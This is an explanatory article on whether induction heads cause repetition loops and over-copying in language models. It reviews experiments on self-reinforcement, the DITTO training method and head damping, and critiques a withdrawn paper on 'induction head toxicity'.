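# Induction heads as a cause of repetition loops and over-copying in language models

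## Repetition loops and induction heads

A repetition loop is a failure in which a language model gets stuck writing the same stretch of text over and over. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) includes an example from OpenAI's GPT-2 Large. The prompt was a mock news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The model's continuation introduced researchers from the "Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México" and then repeated the university's name until the sample ended.

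In over-copying, a related failure, the model reproduces text or answers from its prompt where the task calls for something else. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, reports a mild case. The researchers tracked how well a model predicted each word in the first paragraph of Harry Potter during training. "Mrs" occurs twice in that paragraph before "Dursley" and then, for the first time, before "Potter". For a short period early in training, the model got worse at predicting "Potter" there. The model wrote no text in this test, so the example shows only that it gave the right word a lower probability.

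One possible explanation for both repetition loops and over-copying is induction heads, small components of the model that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and raise the probability of whatever came next that time. But because induction heads respond to repeated text, they would be active inside every loop even if something else had started it and kept it going. This leaves open whether they cause these failures or only respond to text that already repeats.

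Newer models also fall into repetition loops. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) deals with loops in the Gemma 4 models, and *Circular Reasoning* (2026) traces looping in large reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, back to the older phenomenon. A rival account attributes the loops to repetitive training data. Vera Zúñiga (2026) writes in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* that nobody has settled the question across a broad set of pretrained models.

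### What counts as a loop

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, define a loop over a sequence of tokens w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on. The sequence loops with cycle length n if there is a position T such that

w_t = w_{t+n} for every t ≥ T.

The text can be anything before position T, but from T on it repeats every n tokens. In one of their examples, an openly released Pythia model kept repeating the sentence "The ruthenium complexes are more efficient catalysts than the iridium complexes". T is the position of the first "The", and n is the number of tokens in one round of the sentence. Loop onset is at T + n, where the second round begins. The distinction between T and loop onset matters because the sentence is ordinary text until the model starts it again.

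Real outputs are finite, so researchers need a cut-off for counting one as repetitive. Holtzman and colleagues required a phrase of at least two tokens to occur three or more times in a row at the end.

### How a model picks its next token

At each step the model takes the text so far and computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

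p(v) = exp(u_v / τ) / Σ_w exp(u_w / τ)

where u_v is the logit of token v and τ is the temperature, a setting that is normally 1. Temperatures below 1 shift probability toward the tokens that already lead. The model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again on the longer text, so that everything it writes becomes part of its own input.

Entropy, H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one token has all the probability and one bit when two tokens have half each. Low entropy therefore means the model gives nearly all the probability to one token, whether or not that token is sensible.

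To choose a token from these probabilities, greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Beam search keeps several partial continuations and looks for the one with the highest total probability. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. Nucleus sampling does the same, but only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95.

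Holtzman and colleagues compared these rules on GPT-2 Large, using 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. Greedy decoding ended in repetition in 73.66% of cases and beam search with 16 beams in 28.94%. The rate was 0.22% for plain sampling, 0.36% for nucleus sampling at 0.95, and 0.28% for human text. Wider beams looked less repetitive largely because they produced shorter outputs. Plain sampling often produced incoherent text, however.

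Those results established that loops are common when the decoding rule maximises likelihood. They also showed that the search procedure was working correctly, because the model assigns high probability to looping text. In the phrases that Holtzman and colleagues tested, the probability of a phrase rose with each repeat. The decoding rule can affect whether loops appear in the output, but explaining why the model gives them high probability requires examining how it computes its logits.

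### Attention heads and the residual stream

Most of these models are transformers, which keep a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. Every layer reads these vectors and adds its results to them. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits.

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information from one position to another. A head computes a query from the current position and a key from each position it can attend to. How well the query matches each key determines that position's attention weight, and the weights add up to one. The head then uses these weights to average another set of vectors, the values, and adds a transformed version of the average to the residual stream at the current position. Each layer usually also has a feed-forward part, made up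 of neurons, that processes each position separately.

### The induction mechanism

An induction head completes the pattern A B … A with B. Take the text "Mrs Dursley … Mrs" and treat each word as a single token, so that A is "Mrs" and B is "Dursley". In the basic version of the mechanism two heads in different layers cooperate:

1. At "Dursley", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one position back and adds a mark to the residual stream, in effect "preceded by Mrs".
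2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head in a later layer forms a query from the current token. The query fits the mark at "Dursley".
3. The induction head therefore attends to "Dursley", the token after the earlier "Mrs", and not to the earlier "Mrs" itself.
4. It copies the identity of "Dursley" into the residual stream at the second "Mrs", which raises the logit of "Dursley" as the next token.

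*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) locates the mark in a "previous token" subspace, a part of the residual stream that the induction head reads. Ordinary one-layer transformers have no induction heads because an induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer. A single head computes its attention from the two tokens it is comparing, without information about the tokens before them. Olsson and colleagues also found signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head copies the position of the previous "Mrs" and the induction head then attends to the next position.

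The rule holds whatever A and B are. If the model writes "Dursley", that token becomes the new A, the head finds what followed "Dursley" last time, and the model can repeat a whole passage one token at a time. Each copied token lengthens the repeated stretch and supplies the match for the next one, which makes this a plausible explanation of loops. The same operation could hurt the prediction in the Harry Potter example, where the earlier text points to the wrong surname.

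In a comment published with the Anthropic study, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested how well this simple mechanism describes real heads in two-layer models. Removing a head makes a model's predictions worse, and his group measured how much of that loss they could recover by replacing the head's attention with an idealised pattern instead. They recovered 99% for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a rule that attended to exact matches and otherwise to the first token recovered about 65%, and including matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%. The simple mechanism is therefore a good but incomplete approximation of the heads in these models.

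### How researchers identify induction heads

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that passes two tests on repeated random text. The tokens are random so that a head cannot do well by relying on familiar phrases.

The prefix-matching test runs the model on a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times and records the head's attention. The prefix-matching score is the average attention that the head gives, from a repeated token, to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. A score near 1 means that the head puts almost all its attention there, as an induction head would.

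The other test, copying, measures whether the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. The researchers take a sequence of 25 random tokens, convert the head's output directly into logits, and compare the boost for the attended token with the boost for all the tokens in the sequence. They scale the result to run from −1 to 1.

A head can score high on prefix matching but low on copying. In a 13-billion-parameter model, a head that copied text literally scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying, while another, which helped with translation between English, French and German, scored 0.85 and 0.20. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, select heads by prefix matching alone. They cite earlier work by Bansal and colleagues in which copying capacity fell almost linearly as heads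 were removed, and infer that nearly all heads copy to some degree. The choice is reasonable, but a study's "induction heads" may then include some that find the right place and copy little from it directly. The scores also form a continuum, so any count of induction heads depends on a cut-off.

### What the 2022 study established

The Anthropic study was about in-context learning, a model's use of examples or patterns in its prompt without any change to its weights. It measured this broadly, as the improvement in prediction between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Across 34 transformers, induction heads appeared abruptly early in training, during the same period that in-context learning jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a unit of prediction loss. The model's ability to predict "Mrs Potter" also fell during this period.

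Timing alone could mislead, so Olsson and colleagues also tested causation by changing the models. When they altered the architecture so that a one-layer model could form induction heads, in-context learning appeared where it had been absent. They also removed heads one at a time from small models, of one to six layers, and found that removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. They rated the causal evidence as strong for small models with only attention layers. For small models with feed-forward layers, they rated the evidence as strong that induction heads contribute to in-context learning and medium that they account for most of it. They did not remove heads from their full-scale models, which had 13 million to 13 billion parameters, so the evidence for those models was mainly correlational.

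None of these experiments measured repetition loops. The study describes the mechanism behind the explanation and gives good reason to think it is real, but the claim that it causes runaway repetition in a large model needs separate tests.

### Testing for a cause

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) explains that attention patterns do not reliably indicate which heads matter to the output. A head's attention during a loop is therefore not enough to show that the head causes the loop. Researchers have to intervene and observe the effect, which they do in three main ways.

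Ablation removes a head's contribution, usually by replacing its output with zeros or with its average. In a full ablation, every later computation can change in response. Olsson and colleagues mostly used a narrower form that holds the attention patterns of all heads at their original values. With the patterns fixed, the induction head still attends to the right token after a previous-token head is removed, so the test misses most of the previous-token head's effect. Removing a head can also disturb the feed-forward neurons that receive its output, even if the head had no meaningful role, and a useful head can seem unimportant if another head does the same work.

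Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from a different run. To test whether a head contributes to a loop, a researcher could run the model on looping text and on similar text without repetition, then insert the head's output from the second run into the first. If the logit of the loop's next token drops, the head was contributing to it. Patching has an advantage over zeroing the head's output because it inserts an activation the model actually produces.

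Damping is a gentler method that multiplies the head's output by a factor between zero and one while the model is running, to try to weaken a loop while keeping some useful copying. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one example, "induction head descaling" by Wang and colleagues.

Such an experiment proves different things depending on when the intervention happens. Showing only that induction heads are active in loops requires no intervention. *Repetition Neurons* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2024) shows heads with the induction pattern on sequences like "a b c d e c d e c d e", which is good evidence of activity. But the same heads would also respond to ordinary repetition, such as the chorus of a song, so their activity alone doesn't show that they cause loops.

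Testing whether induction heads sustain loops requires intervening after a loop has started. The researcher lets the model repeat the loop a few times, ablates or damps the induction heads, and checks whether the text leaves the loop. Doing the same to an equal number of other heads shows whether any damage would have had that effect. This test should be separate from tests of what starts loops because, as *LoopGuard* (2026) notes, generation that has entered a repetitive, low-entropy state can reinforce itself and become hard to escape.

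To show that induction heads start loops, researchers must intervene before the text begins to repeat and count how many outputs start looping. Many experiments switch the heads off for the whole generation and count the loops at the end. A lower count is then ambiguous, because the model may have entered fewer loops or left them sooner. Switching the heads back on when a loop starts would distinguish these cases.

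What starts a loop may differ from what sustains it. In loops that Mahaut and Franzon followed after ordinary prompts, two heads that favoured continuing the cycle peaked only at about the second cycle, when the text already contained copies to match. That timing fits sustaining the loop better than starting it, though it is only a measurement of activity. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) corrected two tokens at the onset of loops and concluded that entry into a loop often depends on a few sensitive positions where a minimal change can prevent it. The experiment changed the tokens, not the heads, so which components favoured the wrong tokens at those positions remains open.

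## Why a repeated phrase becomes more likely each time

Holtzman and colleagues found that the phrases they tested became more probable with each repeat, but they did not measure how general this effect is or which sentences it affects most. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) set out to measure both in *Learning to Break the Loop*. Only about 0.02% of sentences in Wikitext-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles, repeat the one before, but the model they trained on those articles often repeated one sentence over and over under greedy decoding. In one sample, it wrote that a lunar crater lay on the southern edge of the northern highlands, then repeated that sentence until the sample ended.

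### The 2022 experiment

The model was a transformer with 16 layers and 750 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 Large. The researchers created the repetition themselves by taking a sentence and adding 100 copies of it, then recorded the probability that the model gave to every token in every copy. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikitext-103, 1,000 from a collection of books, and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

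They made the copies by hand because the model does not always loop, and its own loops often contain small changes that make the copies hard to compare. They also wanted to know whether the effect extends to text the model would never write itself, such as the random strings.

Take the sentence "I love oranges." The test compares the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". For a sentence of L tokens with n earlier occurrences in the text, the average token probability is

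TP_n = (1/L) Σ_l p(x_l | n earlier occurrences, x_1 … x_{l−1})

TP_0 is the average token probability the first time the sentence appears. A second measure is the share of tokens whose probability has risen since then. The third, the winner rate, is the share of tokens whose probability has risen and that are also the model's most probable choice, so greedy decoding would copy them.

A single earlier occurrence raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens, even in the random strings. All three measures rose almost without interruption as more copies were added, then levelled off. Xu and colleagues named this the self-reinforcement effect, meaning that the more often a sentence has appeared in the text, the more likely the model is to repeat it.

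Sentences that were more probable at the start reinforced most. With repetition, the probability of sentences from Wikipedia and books rose faster than that of random strings and levelled off higher. Among Wikipedia sentences split into five groups by initial probability, the groups that started higher also ended higher. Greedy decoding is therefore more prone to repetition, because it picks the most probable token at each step and so tends to write the sentences that reinforce most. Sampling writes less probable sentences and can also leave a repeated sentence by chance.

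The researchers controlled the number of copies, so the experiment is good evidence that repetition in the text causes the rise in probability. It is weaker evidence about loops that arise naturally. The researchers showed one example of such a loop, the crater passage, in which the probability of "located" rose in the same way as the model repeated itself. They did not investigate which parts of the network produce the effect, and named the architecture as a subject for later work.

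### Training against the effect

Xu and colleagues then tried to train the effect away with a method called DITTO. It takes a sentence from the training text, repeats it until it fills the model's input, and applies a penalty to each token in the copies:

loss = −log(1 − |p_n − λ·p_{n−1}|)

Here p_n is the token's probability in the nth copy and p_{n−1} is its probability in the previous copy, which the training step treats as fixed. The loss is smallest when p_n = λ·p_{n−1}. With λ = 0.5, a token with probability 0.8 in one copy should have 0.4 in the next and 0.2 in the one after that. The researchers fine-tuned the model for 10,000 steps and gave equal weight to this penalty and ordinary training, so the model could still learn to repeat names and set phrases where they belong.

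They tested the result by giving the model 50 tokens of an article and having it write the next 100 with greedy decoding. The comparison included unlikelihood training, an earlier method that lowers the probability of tokens already in the text. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. MAUVE measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing, on a scale from 0 to 1.

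| Training | Repeated four-token sequences | Repeated sentences | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.20% | 14.50% | 25.68 | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood (token and sequence) | 7.60% | 0.05% | 25.95 | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.00% | 2.85% | 24.33 | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.10% | 0.01% | – | – |

DITTO cut repeated sentences by about four fifths and improved the model's predictions slightly. Unlikelihood training removed more repetition, but its text often had little to do with the prompt. Unlikelihood training also didn't remove the self-reinforcement effect. When the researchers fed that model repeated sentences, their probability still climbed, whereas in the DITTO model it fell quickly. Human judges preferred DITTO to ordinary training 84% of the time under greedy decoding and 65% under nucleus sampling.

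Two variants gave worse results. One penalised a token only when its probability was above the target. The model then cut the probability of a repeated sentence to nearly zero after a single occurrence, which also suppresses useful repetition, and MAUVE fell to 0.66. The other used training examples only 150 tokens long. The self-reinforcing effect returned in longer stretches of repetition, so the model had not learned to avoid repetition in general.

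DITTO has done less well on newer models. *FOCUS & RePAIR*, the 2026 study of token corrections at loop onset, tested it on Llama models whose width had been cut by a quarter to save computation. In Llama 3.1 8B, DITTO reduced the share of outputs dominated by repetition from 7.3% to 5.27%. RePAIR, which trains on pairs of looping and non-looping continuations that diverge where the loop begins, reduced it to 2.23%. In Llama 2 13B, DITTO did not reduce the share, which was 1.13% before and 1.30% after.

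### What later work confirmed

The effect also occurs in much larger models. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) found it in every OPT and LLaMA model they tested, from 125 million to 65 billion parameters. After repeats of "Answer is A", the probability of "A" in LLaMA 7B rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They also found that probabilities approached 1 for random strings, unlike in the earlier results. They suggest that larger models and larger training sets explain the difference.

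Yan and colleagues also looked for the smallest pattern that reinforces itself. They repeated a random sentence 20 times, keeping some of its tokens and replacing the rest with new random tokens each time. When they kept two adjacent tokens, the probability of the second rose from about 0 to 0.4 within a few repeats. When other tokens separated the two, it rose to about 0.2, and the distance made little difference. Even when they kept only one token, its probability rose.

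The basic induction mechanism predicts only the first of these results. If the token just before the target is new each time, an induction head finds no match, yet the target's probability still rises. Something else must contribute, perhaps heads that match on more distant tokens or a general tendency to favour words already in the text. Training could plausibly produce such a tendency, because Yan and colleagues found in 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia text that the more often a word has occurred, the more likely it is to occur again.

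*Penalty Decoding* (2023) addressed the main weakness of the 2022 experiment by measuring reinforcement while a model generated text normally. The effect was strong under greedy decoding but much weaker under sampling, and it was smaller for longer phrases. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports evidence from speech models that listen and talk at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple" into conversations where it had not occurred and counted how often the model used it in the next 20 seconds. Both models they tested used the word more often after more insertions.

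In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated a single word up to 30 times and measured its probability in two places. Directly after the repeated words, the probability rose and levelled off by about 20 copies, as the earlier work would predict. Inside a new sentence that followed, such as "The word I keep thinking about is", it rose at first and then fell as the number of copies grew, in all 13 models. Self-reinforcement therefore applies to continuing a repeated text, and repeating a word does not raise its probability everywhere.

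### A toy calculation

An induction head could produce the effect because each new copy of the phrase gives it one more place to attend to. The following calculation illustrates this with hypothetical numbers chosen for convenience.

Suppose a text contains 100 ordinary tokens followed by k copies of a 10-token phrase, and the model has begun the phrase once more. For the current token, each earlier copy contains one matching position, the token that came next in that copy. Let the head give every matching position an attention score of s and every other position a score of 0. Attention weights come from a softmax, so each match counts e^s and each of the other positions counts 1. The share of attention on the matches is

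a = k·e^s / (k·e^s + 100 + 9k)

If s = 4, e^s is about 54.6, so a single match among 110 positions receives about a third of the attention.

Now suppose that the head adds 6a to the logit of the token it copies, and that without the head one rival token leads by 2.5 logits. If only these two tokens are in play, the copied token has probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^{−(6a − 2.5)})

With no copies in the text, this is 0.08. It then rises as follows.

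| Copies in the text (k) | Attention on matches (a) | Logits added (6a) | Probability of the copied token | Probability with the head damped to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 2.88 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 3.92 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 4.45 | 0.88 | 0.33 |

Greedy decoding chooses the rival token as long as the copied token's probability is below 0.5, and switches to the copied token once the text contains two copies of the phrase. If the same numbers hold for all ten tokens of the phrase, the model writes a third copy, which makes a fourth more probable, and the loop never ends.

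The example reproduces the main features of the 2022 results. The copied token's probability rises with every copy but levels off, because each copy also adds nine tokens that do not match, which keeps a below 54.6/63.6, or 0.86. The ceiling is lower when the copied token starts out less probable. If its rival leads by 6 logits instead of 2.5, its probability still rises with every copy but never passes 0.30. Xu and colleagues similarly found lower ceilings for the improbable random strings in their experiment.

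It also fits the large gap between greedy decoding and sampling. At ten copies, each token has a probability of 0.88, so the chance of sampling all ten tokens of the phrase again is only 0.88^10, or a little over a quarter. Real phrases would have a higher chance of being copied in full because many of their tokens, such as the second half of a name, have no likely alternative.

Attention in real models behaves in a similar way. In the test with repeated single words, Wang found that as copies were added, attention per copy fell but total attention to the copies grew. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the total rose from about 0.11 with three copies to 0.47 with 30. But this was a correlation, and Wang measured it in the new sentence, where the word's probability was falling, so more attention to the copies does not always lead to more copying.

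### Damping in the same example

With a damping factor of d, the head adds 6·d·a logits. Since a cannot exceed 0.86, a factor of 0.4 limits the addition to about 2.06 logits. This is less than the rival token's lead of 2.5, so greedy decoding never gets stuck repeating the phrase, however many copies the text contains.

Damping the head can cause errors when the model should copy. For example, a prompt might give an unusual surname once, and the model should use it again, but a more common name leads by 1.5 logits before the head's contribution. The undamped head adds 2.0 to the surname's logit, which gives the surname a probability of 0.62. With a damping factor of 0.5, the head adds 1.0, the probability drops to 0.38, and the model writes the wrong name.

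In this example, no constant factor both prevents lock-in and lets the model copy the surname. Preventing lock-in at any number of copies requires a factor below about 0.49, while copying the surname requires one of about 0.75 or more. At 0.75, the loop still locks in, but at the third copy instead of the second. With different numbers, one factor could do both. For example, if the common name led by only 0.5, the model would still copy the surname at a factor of 0.4. Experiments are needed to tell whether such a factor exists for a real model, and some of them use logarithmic damping instead of a constant factor.

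### What the example leaves out

Real models have many heads that copy, along with feed-forward neurons that respond to repetition. Other heads work against copying. In loops that the prompt sets up, Mahaut and Franzon found heads that favoured leaving the cycle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that larger models also retrieve tokens by matching earlier text, but through a more complex mechanism than the two-head circuit of small models.

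The fixed score s is another simplification. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examined the induction heads of Llama 2 7B on sentences that repeat an item in a list of alternatives. The heads attended strongly to the repeated item when the wording around it matched, but not in the control sentences. If a longer match generally raises the score, a loop would take hold faster than in the toy calculation, since every token in a loop has a long matching history.

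A more serious objection is that self-reinforcement does not require induction heads at all. Ildiz, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Self-Attention to Markov Models*, analysed a model with a single attention layer, which is too shallow to contain the usual induction circuit. Under simplifying assumptions, including no information about position, the probability that token j follows token i is proportional to

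m_j · π_ij

where m_j is the share of the text so far that consists of token j, and π_ij is a fixed preference for j after i. Frequent tokens therefore become more frequent. Take two tokens with fixed preferences of 0.6 and 0.4. If each makes up half the text, the weaker one has a probability of 0.4. If it makes up only a quarter, its probability drops to 0.18, which reduces its share further. Ildiz and colleagues proved that in the two-token case the weaker token's share shrinks toward zero, and in a simulation with six tokens the output collapsed onto one.

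This account explains why a word that has occurred often keeps coming back, including the single shared token in the experiments by Yan and colleagues. Induction heads better explain how a model reproduces a long sentence in the right order. The two mechanisms could easily operate together, and measuring the rise in probability cannot distinguish between them.

*Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) offers a different theory, in which the next token comes to depend only on the current one as the text grows without limit. Greedy decoding would then always end in a cycle, because each token would always have the same successor. But the probabilities would not keep rising with each copy, so the theory does not explain the rise over the first few copies, though it may describe the plateau in a long loop.

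### Entering a loop and staying in one

The toy calculation also does not explain what produces the second copy. With one copy in the text, the rival still has the higher score, so greedy decoding would not repeat the phrase unless the rival's lead were smaller or another component helped. The induction head is therefore a better explanation for why a loop continues than for why it starts.

The onset test in *FOCUS & RePAIR* is relevant to that difference. The researchers generated 1,000 texts with a Llama model that had no parameters removed, and counted a text as degenerate when a repeated segment made up at least 30% of it. In each degenerate text, they found where the segment began to recur, replaced the first two tokens there with alternatives from the model's top two candidates, and had the model regenerate the rest.

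| Decoding | Degenerate texts before | Degenerate texts after |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling (nucleus, 0.9) | 5.9% | 0.7% |
| Greedy | 26.6% | 10.8% |

The greedy result is more informative because greedy decoding from an unchanged text would have produced the same loop again, so the two new tokens must have caused the drop. Under sampling, a fresh draw would have avoided some loops even with the original tokens, and the figures do not separate that effect from the effect of the replacement. After the replacement, about 40% of the greedy loops continued or turned into another loop, so a bad choice at one point is not the whole cause.

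The replacement tokens were already probable under the model, so it seems that when a model enters a loop, another token was often nearly as likely as the repeated one. The gap is also small at first in the toy calculation, where the two tokens are half a logit apart with one copy in the text. With ten copies, the copied token leads by almost two logits.

Staying in a loop follows a different arithmetic. *FOCUS & RePAIR* gives an upper bound on the probability of a degenerate text:

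P(degenerate) ≤ R · ρ^ℓ

R is the probability of entering a loop, ρ is the highest probability of remaining in it for one more token, and ℓ is the number of consecutive tokens needed for the text to count as degenerate. Halving R halves the bound. A small change in ρ can change the bound much more because it compounds with each token. Over 100 tokens, a ρ of 0.99 contributes a factor of 0.37, while a ρ of 0.95 contributes a factor of 0.006.

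Self-reinforcement raises ρ. When the researchers fed a Llama model repeated copies of a sentence about a cemetery, the probabilities of its tokens rose quickly and stayed near their maximum. If damping induction heads lowered ρ even slightly, it could therefore shorten loops considerably, even with R unchanged. The onset test did not measure ρ directly. Making the same two-token change in the tenth copy of a loop would show how much harder the loop is to leave by then.

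## The claim that induction heads take over in runaway repetition

*Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct claim that induction heads cause runaway repetition. Wang, Yin and colleagues posted the preprint on arXiv in May 2025 and withdrew it on 2 December 2025 with the comment "Need to be refined", which does not identify a particular error. The paper is separate from Wang's 2026 study of repeated single words.

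Their theory is that once a model starts repeating, its induction heads dominate the output and keep the other heads from contributing to it, so the model cannot stop. They called this dominance "induction head toxicity" and tried to reduce it by damping the induction heads. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a survey from March 2026, still used the theory to explain repetition. The withdrawal does not prove the theory wrong, but the withdrawn paper's results support a much weaker claim than the one in its title.

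### Asking a model to repeat a word

The researchers asked models to repeat a token a given number of times, with prompts like "Please repeat this word: apple in 3 times". They picked the token at random from a list of characters, numbers, common words and special symbols, and doubled the requested count from 2 up to 512. For counts above eight, they wrote the first eight copies into the model's answer so that it would follow the format. *Lissard* (2024), an earlier benchmark, also raises the number of requested repetitions to find where a model fails.

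Wang and colleagues tested five models fine-tuned to follow instructions: Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. All five usually wrote more copies than the prompt asked for. The excess grew suddenly as the requested number rose, and some answers ran past the length limit.

The models tended to keep repeating common tokens, especially numbers and simple words, for too long, and often stopped too early with rare ones. The basic induction mechanism does not predict this difference, because it copies whatever token came next last time, whether common or rare. The toy calculation in the previous section suggests how induction heads could still produce it. A token that starts out less probable reaches a lower maximum probability, so the same boost from the heads could make a common word the most probable next token but fail to do so for a rare one. But a boost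 from any other part of the network would have the same effect, so the difference between tokens does not show that induction heads are the source.

### Whether the models lose count

Wang and colleagues rejected the simpler explanation that the models fail to track how many copies they have written, because the models mostly wrote too many copies rather than too few and the excess grew suddenly.

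Neither observation rules out a counting failure. After a long row of "apple", the most likely next word is another "apple". If a model stops only when it recognises that it has reached the target, it will keep going when it loses count and will rarely stop too early. A model that can count only up to some limit would also do well on small targets and fail suddenly on larger ones.

Dai and Fan (2026) later found limits of this kind in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*. They showed 205 models rows of identical items, asked how many there were, and estimated the longest row that each model usually counted exactly. Among models with a measurable limit, the median was 50 items and the highest was 627. For Qwen2.5-7B, the model in which Wang and colleagues tested damping, the limit was 12. Dai and Fan also asked two models to copy such a row. Both copied it exactly up to a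 few hundred items and then made errors like those in the counting test.

Given these limits, Qwen2.5-7B probably could not keep an exact count up to 512. The limits do not directly show why the models overshot, because reading and counting a row is a different task from writing one.

A model can also represent the right count internally but output the wrong one. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked the same three Qwen2.5 models how often "apple" appeared in a list of ten. The two larger models answered correctly, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 8. A simple linear readout could still recover the number of items from that model's residual stream, even in the layers where the wrong answer formed. Venkatesh traced the wrong answer to a late feed-forward block, not to an attention head. If something similar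 happens while a model writes copies, the failure to stop would lie partly outside the attention heads, where Wang and colleagues did not look.

### Finding the heads by patching

To find the induction heads, Wang and colleagues used activation patching on sequences of random tokens. Each sequence contained a prefix token followed by a copy token, then more random tokens, and ended with the prefix token again. A model that continues the pattern should now predict the copy token. The method has three steps:

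1. In the clean run, they gave the model the original sequence and stored the activation of every head.
2. In the corrupted run, they replaced the copy token with a random one, so the model no longer had the right token to copy.
3. In the patched run, they gave it the corrupted sequence again but replaced one head's activation with the one from the clean run. They did this for each head in turn.

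The importance of head j in layer i is the share of the lost logit that its clean activation restores:

I(i,j) = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_corrupt) / (ℓ_clean − ℓ_corrupt)

where ℓ is the logit of the copy token in each run. Suppose the logit is 10 in the clean run and 2 in the corrupted run. If patching one head raises it from 2 to 4, the head has an importance of 0.25.

The researchers counted the 2% of heads with the highest importance as the model's induction heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers with 28 heads each, that is about 16 heads. In the three models they mapped, most of these heads were in the middle and later layers.

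Patching has the advantage of measuring a head's effect on the output, whereas the usual prefix-matching test, as in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), measures attention. But patching can also select a later head that only passes on what an induction head has copied, and a fixed 2% cutoff selects the same proportion of heads in every model, regardless of how many copy. The selected heads are therefore the ones that matter most for copying in this test, and some may not be induction heads.

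A row of one repeated word also makes it hard to tell what a head is doing. At the third "apple" in "apple apple apple", the second "apple" is both an earlier occurrence of the current word and the word that followed one. A head that looks for the same token and a head that looks for the token that followed it can therefore both copy "apple". In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui found that "self-finding heads", like induction heads, respond to repeated sequences. The random sequences separate the two kinds of head better than the repetition task does.

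### The toxicity ratio

Wang and colleagues measured dominance with a "toxicity ratio", the selected heads' share of the importance of all heads at generation step t:

τ_t = Σ_induction |I_t(i,j)| / Σ_all |I_t(i,j)|

The paper calls the model toxic at step t when the ratio reaches 0.65, but does not justify this threshold. In Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio rose sharply when the prompt asked for 512 copies. It stayed relatively low on MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, two sets of multiple-choice questions.

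This is the main evidence for the theory, but it can be explained without a takeover. The researchers selected these heads because they mattered most for copying, so the heads should have a larger share of the influence when the model copies than when it answers exam questions. To show that the heads had taken over, the researchers would have needed to compare a model that overshoots with one that copies the same token and stops on time.

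The timing of the measurement makes the problem worse. They tracked the ratio over 512 new tokens in a run with a target of 512 copies. If each copy takes one token, almost all of that output is requested repetition, so a high ratio there is not a sign of failure. A jump in the ratio as the model passed the target would have been better evidence, but they did not report one.

The ratio's meaning is also unclear outside the random sequences. Measuring importance requires a clean run, a corrupted run and a known token to copy, but an exam question has no token to copy. A row of 100 copies of "apple" can be corrupted in many ways, and replacing one copy tests something different from replacing all of them. The researchers did not specify which version they used at each step, so another group could not reproduce the ratio from their description.

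The ratio also leaves out the feed-forward neurons, so it measures how much the selected heads dominate the other attention heads, not how much they determine the model's output. If the selected heads had 80% of the importance of all heads, the ratio would be 0.8 even if feed-forward neurons contributed most of the logit.

### The entropy argument

To explain why a loop keeps going, Wang and colleagues proposed two lemmas. The first is that once the ratio reaches the threshold, its expected value at the next step is at least as high. Their informal proof is that dominant induction heads make the model continue the pattern, which makes induction more useful at the next step. This plausibly describes self-reinforcement, but the proof assumes the feedback that the lemma should establish.

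The second lemma concerns entropy. It gives a minimum for the expected drop from one toxic step to the next:

E[H(p_t) − H(p_{t+1})] ≥ k · τ_t · log|V|

Here |V| is the size of the vocabulary and k is a positive constant of at most 1 that depends on the pattern. The proof assumes that one token has probability 1 − ε at the later step, which leaves an entropy of about ε·log|V|. It then subtracts this from log|V|, treating log|V| as the entropy at the earlier step. But log|V| is the entropy of a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely, and the distribution of a model already repeating "apple" is far from uniform.

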